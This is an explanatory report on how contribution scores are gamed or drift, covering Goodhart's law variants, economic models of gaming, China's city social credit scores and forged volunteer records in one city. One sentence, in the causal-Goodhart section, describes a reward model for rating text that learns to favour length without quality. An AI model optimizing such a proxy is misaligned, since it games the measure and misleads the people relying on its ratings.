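# Algorithmic measurement of social contribution: how scoring systems were gamed or drifted, and what that implies for AI-run allocation

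## What is a contribution score, and how does Goodhart's law apply to it?

A contribution score is a number or grade that is meant to express how much a person or project has given to others, and that somebody uses to allocate money, access or status. City governments in China give points to residents, ride-hailing companies rate drivers, councils and charities log volunteer hours, and some funders of open-source software (software whose code anyone may read, use and change) divide their grants by formula. Much of what these systems try to measure, such as sitting with a sick neighbor, has no market price, which is largely why people use scores. Measuring contribution would become more pressing in a post-labor economy, where machines do most of the work and wages no longer distribute most income. A state would then need another rule for distributing income, and measured contribution is one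 option, perhaps with AI systems doing the measuring.

People change what they do when a score matters to them, so a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once decisions depend on it. This effect is usually called Goodhart's law.

### The parts of a score

A town might reward people who help elderly neighbors by moving the most active helpers up the queue for subsidized apartments. The contribution is the benefit to the neighbors. The town cannot see that benefit, so it counts hours of help as a proxy, a measure used in place of the contribution. The volunteer, a coordinator or a phone app that checks locations might record the hours. A formula then turns the records into a score, such as one point an hour and double at night. The stakes are how much a person gains or loses when the score changes, here months or years of waiting for a home.

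Any of these parts can fail while the others work. Hours may be recorded accurately and still be a poor measure of how much someone helped. A decent proxy is of little use if the coordinator signs every sheet without reading it. The stakes determine how hard people try to game the other parts, so a sloppy register would do almost no harm if the only prize were a thank-you card.

Proxies can be bad before anyone tries to exploit them. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, says this is partly because designers choose what existing data make easy to measure. One of his examples is the h-index, which ranks scientists by how often other papers cite theirs and is easy to compute from a standard database. Datasets and software are cited less than their importance deserves, so the people who make them get less credit. Manheim describes a deeper problem when the goal itself is unclear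 or the people setting it disagree. A committee may then settle on a compromise measure that tracks nobody's goal. Measures of "contribution" are highly vulnerable to this problem. A councillor who wants to honor sacrifice will count hours, while one who cares about results will not, and more accurate records cannot resolve their disagreement.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The British economist Charles Goodhart first stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that central banks had begun to target the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation, and that each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.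 Goodhart therefore said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway joke, and says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

According to the entry, authorities that set a target may also go easy on manipulation they notice, because they want to show that they met the target. Popular versions of the law leave this out. The town with the volunteer register has the same incentive, since a rising total of recorded hours makes its policy look successful.

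Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, arguably stated the idea before Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell illustrated both effects with police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, apparently including some they had not committed. This made the clearance rate less accurate and sentencing less just.

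Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census and distrusted the vote, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought this was because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until then hardly anyone had used census data for political decisions. Campbell admitted that this evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the comparison is still a good one because weak safeguards don't explain the distrust of the vote.

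The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart or Campbell, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about auditing in British universities. Strathern was restating a line by Keith Hoskin and had examinations in mind, which become less useful for telling students apart the more everyone expects a good result. The sentence is too strong as a general law because it suggests that a target spoils a measure completely and at once, whereas Goodhart described only a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree. For anyone designing a contribution score, the degree of damage matters most, and it depends on how the proxy diverges from the contribution.

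### Four ways for a proxy to come apart from a contribution

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often operate together.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest variant. Anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy selects partly for noise. Suppose a foundation gives grants to the hundred software packages with the most downloads. A download count reflects usefulness, but also accidents, such as a company's automated system fetching the same package thousands of times a day. The top packages will tend to have been both useful and lucky, so on average they will be less useful than their counts suggest. This happens even when nobody cheats, and only a perfect measure would avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician who knows how large the noise is can scale each estimate back towards the average. But if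 the noise is equally large for every package, this correction doesn't change the ranking, so the same hundred packages get the money.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values at which the usual relationship between score and contribution no longer holds. A volunteer who logs ten hours a week probably helps more than one who logs two, but one who logs ninety probably doesn't help nine times as much as the one who logs ten. The ninety-hour volunteer may be exhausted, or may be counting nights asleep on call. The town fitted its formula to ordinary volunteers, and a large prize then leads people to log hours in a range where nobody had checked the formula.

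How much harm a measure does at its extremes depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. When the error follows a bell curve, the damage is slight. When the error follows a power law, in which enormous values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, higher scores go with lower true values among the highest scorers. A week has only 168 hours, but downloads have no natural limit, so paying people by download count is riskier than paying them by the hour.

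In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the proxy, but the goal does not change with it. Suppose the members who post most on a help forum are also the most useful, because knowledgeable people have more to say. If the administrators urge everyone to post more, members post more without knowing more, so the post count becomes a worse guide to who is useful, although everyone has done as asked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for AI models that rate text. If good answers are long only because informative answers are, a model that has learned to favor length will select longer answers that are no better.

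*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. If a software project pays for each bug fixed, a programmer can plant bugs and then fix them, leaving the project worse off than it would have been without the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this type of case with a possibly legendary story about colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began breeding them.

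The distinctions matter because a remedy for one mechanism does not work on the others. Better data will reduce the noise in a download count but will not stop people from planting bugs. An inspector can catch planted bugs but will find nothing wrong on the forum.

### Effort moves towards what the score counts

A score can also do harm when every record in it is true. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain how in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using a model of an employer and a worker with several tasks. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees only noisy signals of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each signal. The important assumption is that how burdensome the work is depends only on total effort, so an hour is equally burdensome whichever task it goes to.

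Now suppose only one of the two tasks can be measured. Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one raises the worker's pay and takes no extra effort, so the worker shifts time to the measured task, and shifts more as the pay rate for that task rises. It follows that the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the case for paying by results on any other activity that competes with it for the same person's time. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage, even when part of the work can be measured well and workers respond strongly to incentives.

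The paper's example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. In its model, teachers can work harder, as supporters expected, and also, as opponents expected, drop curiosity, creative thinking, and written and spoken expression in favor of the basic skills that standardized tests cover.

Contribution scores often reward one task and miss another that competes for the same effort. If a funder pays an open-source maintainer per accepted change, the maintainer has reason to write changes and less reason to review other people's code or answer a newcomer's questions. An audit would find nothing wrong, since the changes are real. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that firms separate the jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the others to someone with weak ones. That is harder to arrange among neighbors or unpaid programmers, who choose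 their own tasks and often do a bit of everything. The result also assumes that work on one task makes the other harder. Less effort shifts away from the unmeasured task when doing one makes the other easier, as when writing code makes someone a quicker reviewer.

### What higher stakes do to the information in a score

People differ both in how much they contribute and in how good they are at raising a score by other means. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) builds a theory on these differences. Each person has a "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and a "gaming ability", which determines how easily they can push the visible action higher. An observer sees one number that mixes the two. As the stakes rise, the number reflects gaming ability more and the natural action less.

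A simple version shows how large the effect can be. Let a person's score be

S = T + e + k·g

where T is true contribution, e is recording error, g is skill at gaming, and k is a number that rises with the stakes. Suppose that T has a variance of 1 across the population, e a variance of 0.25 and g a variance of 1, and that the three are independent of one another. The variance of the score is then 1 + 0.25 + k², and the share of it that reflects true contribution is 1/(1.25 + k²).

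The last column of the table gives the share of people with above-average true contribution who would get nothing if a program paid only the half of the population with the highest scores. The calculation assumes that all three quantities follow the bell curve.

| k | Variance of S | Share from true contribution | Share from error | Share from gaming skill | Above-average contributors who get nothing |
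|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 44% | 11% | 44% | 27% |
| 2 | 5.25 | 19% | 5% | 76% | 36% |

With nothing at stake (k = 0), the score is a good if imperfect guide to true contribution. If somebody scores 3 points above average, the best estimate of their true contribution is 2.4 points above average at k = 0, 1.3 at k = 1 and 0.6 at k = 2. At k = 2, about three quarters of the variation in scores comes from differences in gaming skill. Recording error is the same size in every row, so better record-keeping, the obvious remedy at k = 0, would help very little at k = 2.

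These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real system, and two of the assumptions behind them are questionable. The first is that generosity and skill at presenting it are independent. High stakes do less damage if the most generous people are also the best at presenting their generosity, and more if helping others leaves them no time to fill in forms. In the classic signaling models that go back to the economist Michael Spence, people with more of the desired quality can also raise their signal more easily. Everyone may then exaggerate, but the ranking stays the same, and an observer can infer each person's true quality. Whether a contribution score degrades under pressure therefore depends on who is good at gaming it, which is an empirical question.

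The other doubtful assumption is that stakes don't change T. A reward may persuade people to help more, in which case true contribution rises along with the gaming. The formula describes only how well the score distinguishes between people, so a program could increase the total help the town gets even if its score distinguishes poorly between them.

Re-estimating the formula on fresh data does not remove the problem. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a decision-maker who sets rewards according to a score, watches people adapt, refits the rule to the new data, and repeats until the rule stops changing. In one illustration, the rule starts by raising the reward one point for each point of score and settles at 0.7. The decision-maker would do better to commit to a lower figure, perhaps 0.6, even though the data people then generate would seem to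 justify about 0.75. Weaker rewards reduce manipulation, which makes the score more informative, and this gain outweighs the loss from making less use of the information. The commitment is hard to keep because the latest data will always appear to justify giving the score more weight.

### Gaming, score inflation, drift and exclusion error

Gaming a contribution score means raising it without raising the contribution it stands for. Gaming includes fraud, such as reporting invented hours, and conduct that breaks no rule, such as splitting one useful software change into ten small ones. Neither a high score nor a sudden rise is evidence of gaming, so showing it requires a check on the contribution that is independent of the score, such as an inspection, a confession or the tracing of false accounts.

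Score inflation occurs when the same performance earns a higher score than it used to. In the formula above, if everyone had the same gaming skill, higher stakes would raise every score by the same amount, leaving the ranking intact and losing no information. Scores can also inflate without gaming when raters become more lenient, as when passengers begin to give five stars for a ride that once earned four. Inflation does harm when the scale has a maximum, because scores bunch up near it, good and ordinary work look alike, and a single bad mark counts for a great deal. To detect inflation, a researcher needs a second measure of performance that has held steady while the scores climbed.

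Drift is a change over time in what a system rewards or punishes, away from its stated purpose. The people who run the system cause it, and it can happen even if the people being scored behave as before. For example, a Chinese city's credit score would drift if officials set it up to encourage honest dealing but later began deducting points for complaints to higher authorities. Researchers can look for drift by comparing successive versions of the rules and examining how officials apply them. A rule change alone does not prove drift, since a city may amend its rules to bring them closer to the original aim.

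An exclusion error is the denial of a reward or benefit to someone who qualifies under the rules. Causes include faulty records, missed deadlines, lost passwords and forms that applicants cannot read. These errors are the easiest failure to overlook, because the people affected are missing from the list of recipients and many never appeal. The number of successful appeals is therefore only a minimum estimate of how many errors occurred.

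Efforts to reduce gaming often increase exclusion. If the town requires a coordinator's signature for every hour, the register will lose some invented hours, but it will also lose the real hours of a woman who does her neighbor's shopping and has never met the coordinator.

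## What did China's city credit scores reward, and how did the rules change?

China has no national score for its citizens. The name "social credit" covers several systems, which are often mistaken for a single algorithm that scores 1.4 billion people and uses surveillance cameras to adjust their scores in real time. *Trusting by Numbers* (Liu and Rona-Tas, 2024), a study of one city's rules, distinguishes four of these systems; SCCEI, a research center at Stanford University, summarizes the study in *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*. Government agencies keep blacklists of people and companies that have seriously broken the law. A state-run system compiles financial credit records. Technology firms produce commercial scores that predict who will repay a debt. Some city governments collect data on residents' behavior, convert it into points, and attach rewards and punishments.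 The city scores give points for volunteering and donations, so they come closest to a state-run score of social contribution.

The best-known punishment, the travel ban, comes from the Supreme People's Court's blacklist of people who ignored court judgments. The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* (2019) reports that by the end of 2018 the ban had stopped people on the list from buying 17 million plane tickets and 5.4 million high-speed train tickets. Nobody computes a score to decide who is listed, as the research group Digital Asia Hub points out in a report on two cities that did have scores.

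Liu and Rona-Tas found 19 city scores among about 330 cities. In *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, Chen and Grossklags (2025) found 56 in the spring of 2024, 55 run by cities and one by the island province of Hainan. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since the smaller count covers systems that combine rewards with punishments, while the systems in the larger count mostly hand out rewards. Even 55 is a small share of China's roughly 700 prefecture-level and county-level cities.

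### Suining and Rongcheng

Suining, a poor county in Jiangsu province, began scoring its residents in January 2010. It was one of the earliest attempts, and it went badly. *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025) reconstructs the case from local documents and press reports. The county's Party committee blamed slow growth partly on local character, and had published a book that called the population "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious". Everyone started with 1,000 points. Residents lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy, 50 for a traffic violation and 100 for spreading misinformation. Those with more than 970 points got an A, and those with fewer than 600 got a D. Officials were supposed to use the grades in licensing, government tenders and welfare.

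In March the county published the first results, 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones, on the front page of its newspaper, with names, addresses and total scores. The Southern Metropolis Daily, known for its investigative reporting, attacked the scheme, and journalists and academics across the country took up the story. Some compared the scores to the "good citizen certificates" that occupying forces had issued during the Second Sino-Japanese War. The county dropped some of the deductions and kept the rest, without telling the press what it had changed. Later English-language reports wrongly said it had closed the system down.

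Rongcheng, a small coastal city in Shandong province, later became a national model. Its villages kept score on paper. A South China Morning Post reporter followed Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers" in a single village. Each day she walked the village writing down what her neighbors did for the community, and each month she added up the points on a calculator. One man got two points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop. Another got 30 for giving the village meeting room a television worth 3,000 yuan (about $445). Two villagers got ten points each for having a son in the army in Tibet. High scorers received more rice, cooking oil and cash from the village committee.

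At two points for eight hours of work, a villager without money to give would have to work 120 hours to match the points for the television, and 40 hours to match those for a son in Tibet. Having a son in Tibet isn't something the parent did for the village.

The village rules also took points away for littering or neglecting elderly parents, but according to Yang, nobody lost any in the first year. The villagers may have behaved well, or the woman who kept the notes may have preferred to record good deeds because she had to live among the people she was writing about.

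Every adult in the city started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose points in more than 200 ways. Blood donation, volunteering, reporting counterfeit goods and attracting investment raised the score, and traffic offenses, tax evasion and broken contracts lowered it. Grades ran from AAA to D. Residents with an AAA grade got a free medical check-up, 30 cubic meters of free water a year, 300 yuan off the heating bill and better terms on bank loans. Residents with a D lost access to government subsidies and could not apply for government jobs.

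Public employees had more reason than others to care about their scores. Seven years after the government started the system, few people on the city's streets had heard of their score, and a taxi driver dismissed it as propaganda. But a senior employee at the public hospital said she now drove more carefully, because for a traffic offense she would lose points as well as pay a fine. She also said that anyone applying for a permanent post at a public institution needed an A or better.

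### The rulebook of "Meritown"

Liu and Rona-Tas give the most detailed account of what such a score contains. They studied a county-level city of a million people in northeast China, which they give the pseudonym Meritown. Officials treat it as a national model, and its score covers a wider range of behavior than any other in the country. Their main source is the city's 2019 regulation on scoring. They also read 45 other local policy documents, observed three communities, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials between 2019 and 2022. They checked each scoring rule against national legal databases to see whether the law already penalized the act.

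The regulation has 389 rules, of which 124 add points and 265 deduct them. Each adult has a score tied to their national identity number, starting at 1,000 points, which counts as an A. Traffic police, banks and other agencies supply some of the data. Staff of village and residential committees report everyday conduct, such as how people dispose of their trash. There are eight grades. Residents with the highest, AAA, get perks such as a heating discount, and those with the lowest, D, face police monitoring. Residents can appeal online.

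The rewards fall into five areas, which Liu and Rona-Tas label donations, volunteer work, governmental work, social honor and reporting problems. Only donations and volunteering are contributions in the ordinary sense of giving something to other people. Work for the government may benefit others too, but it most directly helps an official with a task to complete. Rewards for social honor repeat a judgment that someone else has already made.

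### What a single total hides

Meritown's score counts good and bad conduct in the same points, so volunteering can offset abuse. Volunteering for 300 hours earns 50 points and abusing a family member loses 50, so a resident who does both ends up with the same score as one who does neither. At that rate, a point is worth six hours of volunteering, and the points for every other rule can be converted into hours.

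| Act in Meritown | Points | Same points in hours of volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in COVID-19 control | +100 | 600 |
| Volunteering for 300 hours | +50 | 300 |
| Going without a mask during the pandemic | −10 | 60 |
| Tutoring privately while teaching at a public school | −20 | 120 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 | 300 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 | 300 |

Few people would defend this list as a moral ranking. A bankruptcy may be nobody's fault, and a court would ask about intent and circumstances before treating one like an assault. Any set of weights would let some amount of good deeds offset some amount of harm, so the problem isn't specific to the weights Meritown chose. Whoever reads the score, perhaps a bank clerk or a hiring committee, sees only the total.

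The city limited these trades for some acts. Seventy-one "severe" offenses lower a resident's grade immediately, regardless of their point total, so a drunk-driving conviction takes someone from AAA straight to B. With this sensible fix, the city in effect admitted that the total can't be trusted for the cases that matter most.

Chen and Grossklags found that under the published rules in Yiwu, a trading city in Zhejiang province, a donation of 3,000 to 10,000 yuan earns two points, and a driver loses one for ignoring a traffic signal. A driver can therefore offset the points lost for two offenses by donating about $415. This is not gaming in the strict sense, because the donation is real, but the score is no longer a good measure of the person's driving. Donations under 3,000 yuan earn nothing, so a poor person may get no credit for giving a larger share of their income than a rich neighbor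 who earns points.

Yiwu's drivers can work this out because the city publishes its points schedule. Hangzhou, the provincial capital, does not disclose how it calculates its score, so it is harder for residents to plan such trade-offs or find mistakes. Chen and Grossklags suggest that cities may keep their methods vague on purpose, so that people who don't know what counts will be careful in everything they do.

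### Rules that followed the campaign of the day

Meritown changed its rules as its officials' priorities changed. When the city ran a campaign for civic engagement, it added more rewards for volunteering. During the pandemic, it quickly added the penalty for going without a mask and the 100 points for helping with disease control. Someone who helped could earn twice as many points as a neighbor who had spent 300 hours on other volunteer work.

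Whether this counts as drift depends on the stated purpose, which is very broad. The purpose in official documents is to promote order and "civilized" behavior, which covers almost any rule, including one about masks in an epidemic. A city also has good reasons to want help in an emergency. But a resident's scores from 2019 and 2021 then measure different things, and a reader can't tell from either number which campaign was running at the time.

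Penalties for petitioning are a much clearer case. Petitioning, which is legal, means appealing to higher authorities when local officials fail to resolve a complaint. Local governments dislike it because it makes them look bad. In Meritown, political acts make up 25% of the severe offenses, the largest share of any category, and 67% of the political offenses involve petitioning the local government.

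In July 2018, several years after Rongcheng's system began, the city's government issued a separate regulation on the credit of petitioners. Petitioners lost 50 points for petitioning near the site of an important meeting. They received an automatic D for petitioning in a "sensitive area" of Beijing or letting foreign media make use of their complaint. Another rule deducted ten points for each repeated complaint made "in spite". One man, surnamed Gao, had sent more than 1,000 online letters about his mother's medical dispute, which had lasted two decades. Officials applied the ten-point rule to the 95 complaints he had made in the three weeks after the rules took effect, and he lost 950 points and fell to a D, the South China Morning Post reported.

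Nothing in that record suggests that Gao lied, cheated anyone or broke a promise. Officials had presented the score as a measure of trustworthiness, but it now measured how much trouble a person caused them. They could change what it measured by adding one line to the list of deductions, without changing the formula.

### Who had the chance to earn points

Meritown monitors its own employees most closely. Government staff lose points for playing cards at work or for a bad attitude towards members of the public. They also have more ways to gain points than other residents, and they must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion. Since 2020 only volunteering has counted towards this requirement. Promotion is a far larger reward than a discount on heating, and eligibility for it now depends on a single proxy. Liu's dissertation on the city, *Governing Everything*, describes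 how state agencies' demand for evidence of good governance shaped records, which is reason enough to distrust the volunteering totals.

Ordinary residents mostly depend on small rewards, such as two points for ten hours of volunteering. Urban residents get 48% of the reward opportunities and face 12% of the penalties, while rural residents get 6% and face 28%.

These percentages make the gap look larger than it is. Stanford SCCEI also reports that 81% of the reward rules and 67% of the penalty rules apply to everyone, so the rural and urban figures can only be shares of the remaining rules, which target particular groups. On that reading, about 11 reward rules are specific to urban residents and one or two to rural residents, while roughly 24 penalty rules are specific to rural residents and 10 to urban residents. A farmer would still have less chance of reaching the top grade than an equally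 generous office worker.

Some scores put people at a disadvantage because data about them is missing. In another city, where the rules included a category for financial credit, an official told researchers that some farmers had never needed a bank loan, so the city had no data to calculate that part of their score.

### Scores that hardly anyone noticed

Other cities made their scores voluntary and attached only benefits. Xiamen and Fuzhou, both in Fujian province, launched theirs in 2018, and Digital Asia Hub interviewed the operators in spring 2019. Both scores run from 0 to 1,000. Fuzhou gives 500 points on registration and bases the other 500 on records from more than 630 public bodies. Paying social insurance on time, giving blood, volunteering, sorting waste and working as a teacher or doctor all raise the score. A person loses between 5 and 150 points for breaking a law, but only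 after the responsible agency has brought a formal charge.

One of the odder proxies is "employment strength", a component of Fuzhou's score that is supposed to capture how conscientious a person is. The data come only from public bodies, so private-sector employees are less well represented than civil servants, however hard they work.

The benefits resembled those of a loyalty card. A Fuzhou resident with 686 points or more got 20% off subway rides, and a good score in either city let people borrow library books without a deposit. A low score carried no penalty, and officials said they had no legal basis for imposing one.

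Fuzhou reported 1.7 million registered users in a city of 6.9 million, and 64% of them had used their score at least once. In Xiamen, 210,059 people had registered, about 5% of the population, and 53% of them had used it. So around 16% of Fuzhou's residents and fewer than 3% of Xiamen's had ever used their score. Several users in Fuzhou had registered only because they already had the city's app for the subway, and they knew very little about the score. In Xiamen, the researchers met nobody outside the library who had heard of the city's score.

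Suzhou, a rich city near Shanghai, named its score after the osmanthus flower. Residents could raise it by donating blood or volunteering and lower it by defaulting on a loan or breaking traffic rules, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2019). About 1.63 million of 13 million inhabitants had signed up by 2021, according to a Dutch journalist cited by DataEthics.eu. In September 2020 the city launched a second score, the Civilization Code, and withdrew it three days later after a public outcry, so people did care about being scored once they noticed it. Sign-ups have since grown in at least one city, Hangzhou, from 1.87 million users in the 2021 figures to more than five million by the time Chen and Grossklags collected their data in 2024, though registering for a score doesn't mean using it.

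Fear of protests could lead a city to give almost everyone the same rating. Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hobbling Big Brother*, studied an eastern coastal city they call City Z, which had been rating its adult residents on 189 indicators since 2018. In internal data from November 2020, 6,892,409 of 6,914,564 people (99.7%) were rated "good" and 462 were rated "excellent". Residents did not know that the city was rating them, and the subway discount meant to reward high scorers went to anyone with the city's phone app. One official told the researchers that dividing people into levels would certainly cause protests. Tsai and colleagues speculate, from their interviews and the data, that the city had "rigged" the system to satisfy its superiors, who had demanded a score for every citizen by 2020.

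In City Z, the score was worthless even though residents had nothing at stake and so had no reason to game it. This was apparently because the officials who ran it had something to lose by distinguishing between residents.

Surveys nevertheless find high approval of social credit. Kostka (2019) and Liu (2022), both cited by Chen and Grossklags, found more support among people with higher incomes and more education. Chen and Grossklags attribute this to the benefits, which favor city dwellers. That is plausible, but so few people know their own score that many respondents must be approving of the idea rather than their experience of it. Some may also hesitate to criticize a government program to a stranger.

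### What Beijing restricted, and where the scores stand

The central government never had a single position on city scores. China's central bank stopped a system in the city of Jiaxing in 2015 because it treated citizens unfairly, and one of the bank's deputy governors warned in 2017 against using scores to sort people into classes. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, was the main backer of local scores. In 2019 Caixin Global reported that the central bank was urging cities planning new systems to be cautious, while a local NDRC official argued that local governments "should be allowed to explore".

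Binding limits followed in 2020, when the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline known as Document 49. Under the guideline, which the Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission (2025) in Chongqing sent to its departments again in September 2025, an agency may record someone as dishonest only based on a document with legal force, such as a court judgment or an administrative penalty. Notes kept by a neighbor do not qualify. Penalties must have a basis in law, regulation or central policy, and agencies may not add their own even if they consider the existing ones too weak. Blacklists that did not meet the new standards by the end of 2021 became void.

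Beijing also used a score to discipline the cities themselves. The NDRC has them rated each month on a 100-point scale. Chen and Grossklags found that more than half of the points in the 2022 criteria concerned business and government credit, with no particular emphasis on having a personal score. Cities lost many points for falsified materials or excessive use of credit measures.

The main text now in force is *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*, which the General Offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued jointly in March 2025. Localities "with the conditions" to do so may evaluate individuals and use the results as a reference when they offer incentives to trustworthy people. The evaluations may not include private or non-credit information. In 2020 a central policy document was enough to justify a penalty that took away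 someone's rights, but the Opinions require a law, an administrative regulation or a local regulation. A city's legislature can still pass a local regulation on social credit, as Hangzhou's did in 2021, but a notice from the mayor's office is not enough.

A national catalogue lists what may go into a public credit record. The NDRC and People's Bank of China divide the 2025 edition into 13 categories, including court judgments, contract performance and honors for honesty. Public bodies may not add anything else unless a law or central policy allows it. None of the category names mentions volunteering, donations or blood. Some of these might still be recorded through an award for honesty, and Document 49 lets localities draw up supplementary catalogues under their own regulations. Read literally, though, the catalogue excludes most of what made the city scores resemble a contribution score.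 The edition is valid for two years from March 2025, according to the accompanying notice.

The rules on credit repair, the procedure for clearing a bad record, have also become more specific. The Opinions require agencies to stop publishing a record and lift the penalties promptly once a person or company has completed the repair. According to the Chinese government's *China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025), a June 2025 plan made the Credit China website receive all repair applications. The NDRC issued detailed measures that took effect on April 1, 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025). The central bank's one-time repair policy, presented in December 2025, applies to people's financial credit records, not city scores.

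A national social credit law has been in draft since November 2022 and had still not been enacted in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. The push for uniform scoring now focuses on companies. In April 2026 Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reported plans for unified rules on evaluating corporate credit, partly to help small firms borrow. City scores for individuals remain legal and optional, since the Opinions neither abolish nor require them. In May 2026 Yuzhong's commission was still instructing its departments to carry out the Opinions. No official text gives the number of cities that still run a score.

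Backer (2025), a law scholar who translated the Opinions, sees the ambitions of 2014 as largely intact and the method as more cautious. The Opinions give this view some support, since they encourage the use of credit in village and neighborhood governance, where Yang kept her notebooks.

### The case for scores as law enforcement

Defenders of social credit argue that it makes people obey laws they could otherwise ignore, because breaking the law in one area has consequences in many others. China has had serious trouble with fraud, counterfeit goods and unsafe food, and a creditor who wins in court may still not get paid. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the German research institute MERICS, likewise describes the system's main purpose as enforcing existing laws and regulations. Beijing Review, a state magazine, says travel restrictions pressure debtors without affecting their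 basic needs.

In Meritown, established law already penalized 66% of the acts that cost points and 83% of the severe offenses. The defenders are therefore right about most of the rulebook, and it was not pure moral policing. But about 90 of the 265 penalties, including about 12 for severe offenses, were for acts the law did not punish. A single rule about petitioning could do more harm than 50 unused ones, and these counts don't show how often officials applied each rule.

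The 66% also supports the defenders' case less than it seems to. When a traffic officer reports an offense to the credit office, the officer has already caught the driver, and the law already provides a fine. Losing points adds to the punishment but doesn't make the next offender more likely to be caught. A second penalty would be useful if courts and agencies could identify offenders but not make them comply, as with debtors who ignore a judgment. The blacklist deals with those debtors directly, without using points that they could regain by giving blood.

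No one knows whether the scores made anyone more law-abiding. Digital Asia Hub visited Fuzhou and Xiamen in 2019 and suggested comparing them with cities that had no score. Six years later, Chen and Grossklags were still calling for a comprehensive study of the system's effects.

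## What happens when volunteering is counted and rewarded?

Volunteer hours can be faked even when other people witness the work, because the person who records them often has a quota to meet. The sociologist Chuncheng Liu, co-author of the study of Meritown's scoring rules, saw this happen in the city. Between 2019 and 2021 he spent ten months in the offices of three grassroots committees, one in an urban neighborhood and two in villages, and interviewed 108 officials, volunteers and residents. *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"* (Liu and boyd, 2026) compares what he saw with danah boyd's fieldwork at the US Census Bureau.

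### How Meritown made its records

Grassroots committees are semi-official bodies that carry out state tasks in a neighborhood or village. Since a national campaign began in 2018, they have also organized volunteers to clean streets or make dumplings for elderly residents. Meritown's government claimed more than 3,000 such events a month. About 30% of residents had a volunteering record, and recorded hours exceeded six million.

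The city accepted an event as valid only if more than 15 people took part and it lasted more than 90 minutes. The committee also had to upload a group photograph of all the participants, two pictures of them at work, and check-in and check-out records from the city's phone app. These conditions measured the size of an event rather than whether it helped anyone, so an hour that two neighbors spent with a sick man would not count.

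Most of the recorded events took place, but they rarely lasted 90 minutes and few drew enough people, so committee staff altered the records to meet the requirements. Suppose eight people pick up litter for 45 minutes, which is six hours of volunteering. If the staff enter 16 people and a little over 90 minutes, the city records more than 24 hours, which is more than four times the actual total.

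The photographs were harder to fake. Staff filled out the group shots with passers-by, one another and sometimes Liu. When a crowd gathered at the office for another reason, they took several pictures to use later. During the pandemic the city required volunteers to wear masks in photographs, and staff added the masks with an editing app. In November 2021 one committee found an app that removes objects from pictures. Its staff photographed a village dump, erased the garbage and uploaded the result as proof of a clean-up they had never organized.

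Some of the forged records were for volunteer events that had happened. Before an inspection in June 2021, the provincial government asked for sign-in sheets, which Meritown's own system had never required. Five years of records failed the new standard, and officials spent weeks forging the missing signatures. An auditor who detected the forgery would have been wrong to conclude that nobody had volunteered. The photograph of the clean dump would probably have done better in an audit because it was the kind of evidence the rules required.

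### Why supervisors let the fakes pass

Township officials checked the reports by counting the people in each photograph and comparing the count with the list of participants. If a picture showed too few people, they sent it back, and the committee uploaded another, often with different people in it. The officials were not fooled, because erasing garbage from the pictures left smeared textures and odd edges that anyone looking closely would notice.

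In September 2021 a township official paid a surprise visit to an event that a committee had reported as in progress, and found that the volunteers had already left. She scolded the staff member but did not report her. She explained that the danger was a more senior inspector who might sample the same record, and advised the staff member to "fake something that is more convincing". The official had already persuaded her superiors to inspect two committees a month instead of five.

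The township needed high totals to show that the campaign was succeeding, so an accurate count would have hurt the official as much as the committee. Goodhart noticed the same leniency among authorities that set their own targets. More inspectors might not have helped, because their bosses also wanted high totals. A township employee called Chao told Liu that "faking data is the only skill I have now", and wondered what else in the government's records was fake.

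Liu and boyd argue that such records are not simply failures, because all state data depart from reality somewhere and officials often care more about what a record does than what it represents. In their American example, when census workers cannot reach a household, the Census Bureau estimates who lives there from other sources. The individual record is partly invented, but leaving it blank would count the household as empty and make the national total less accurate.

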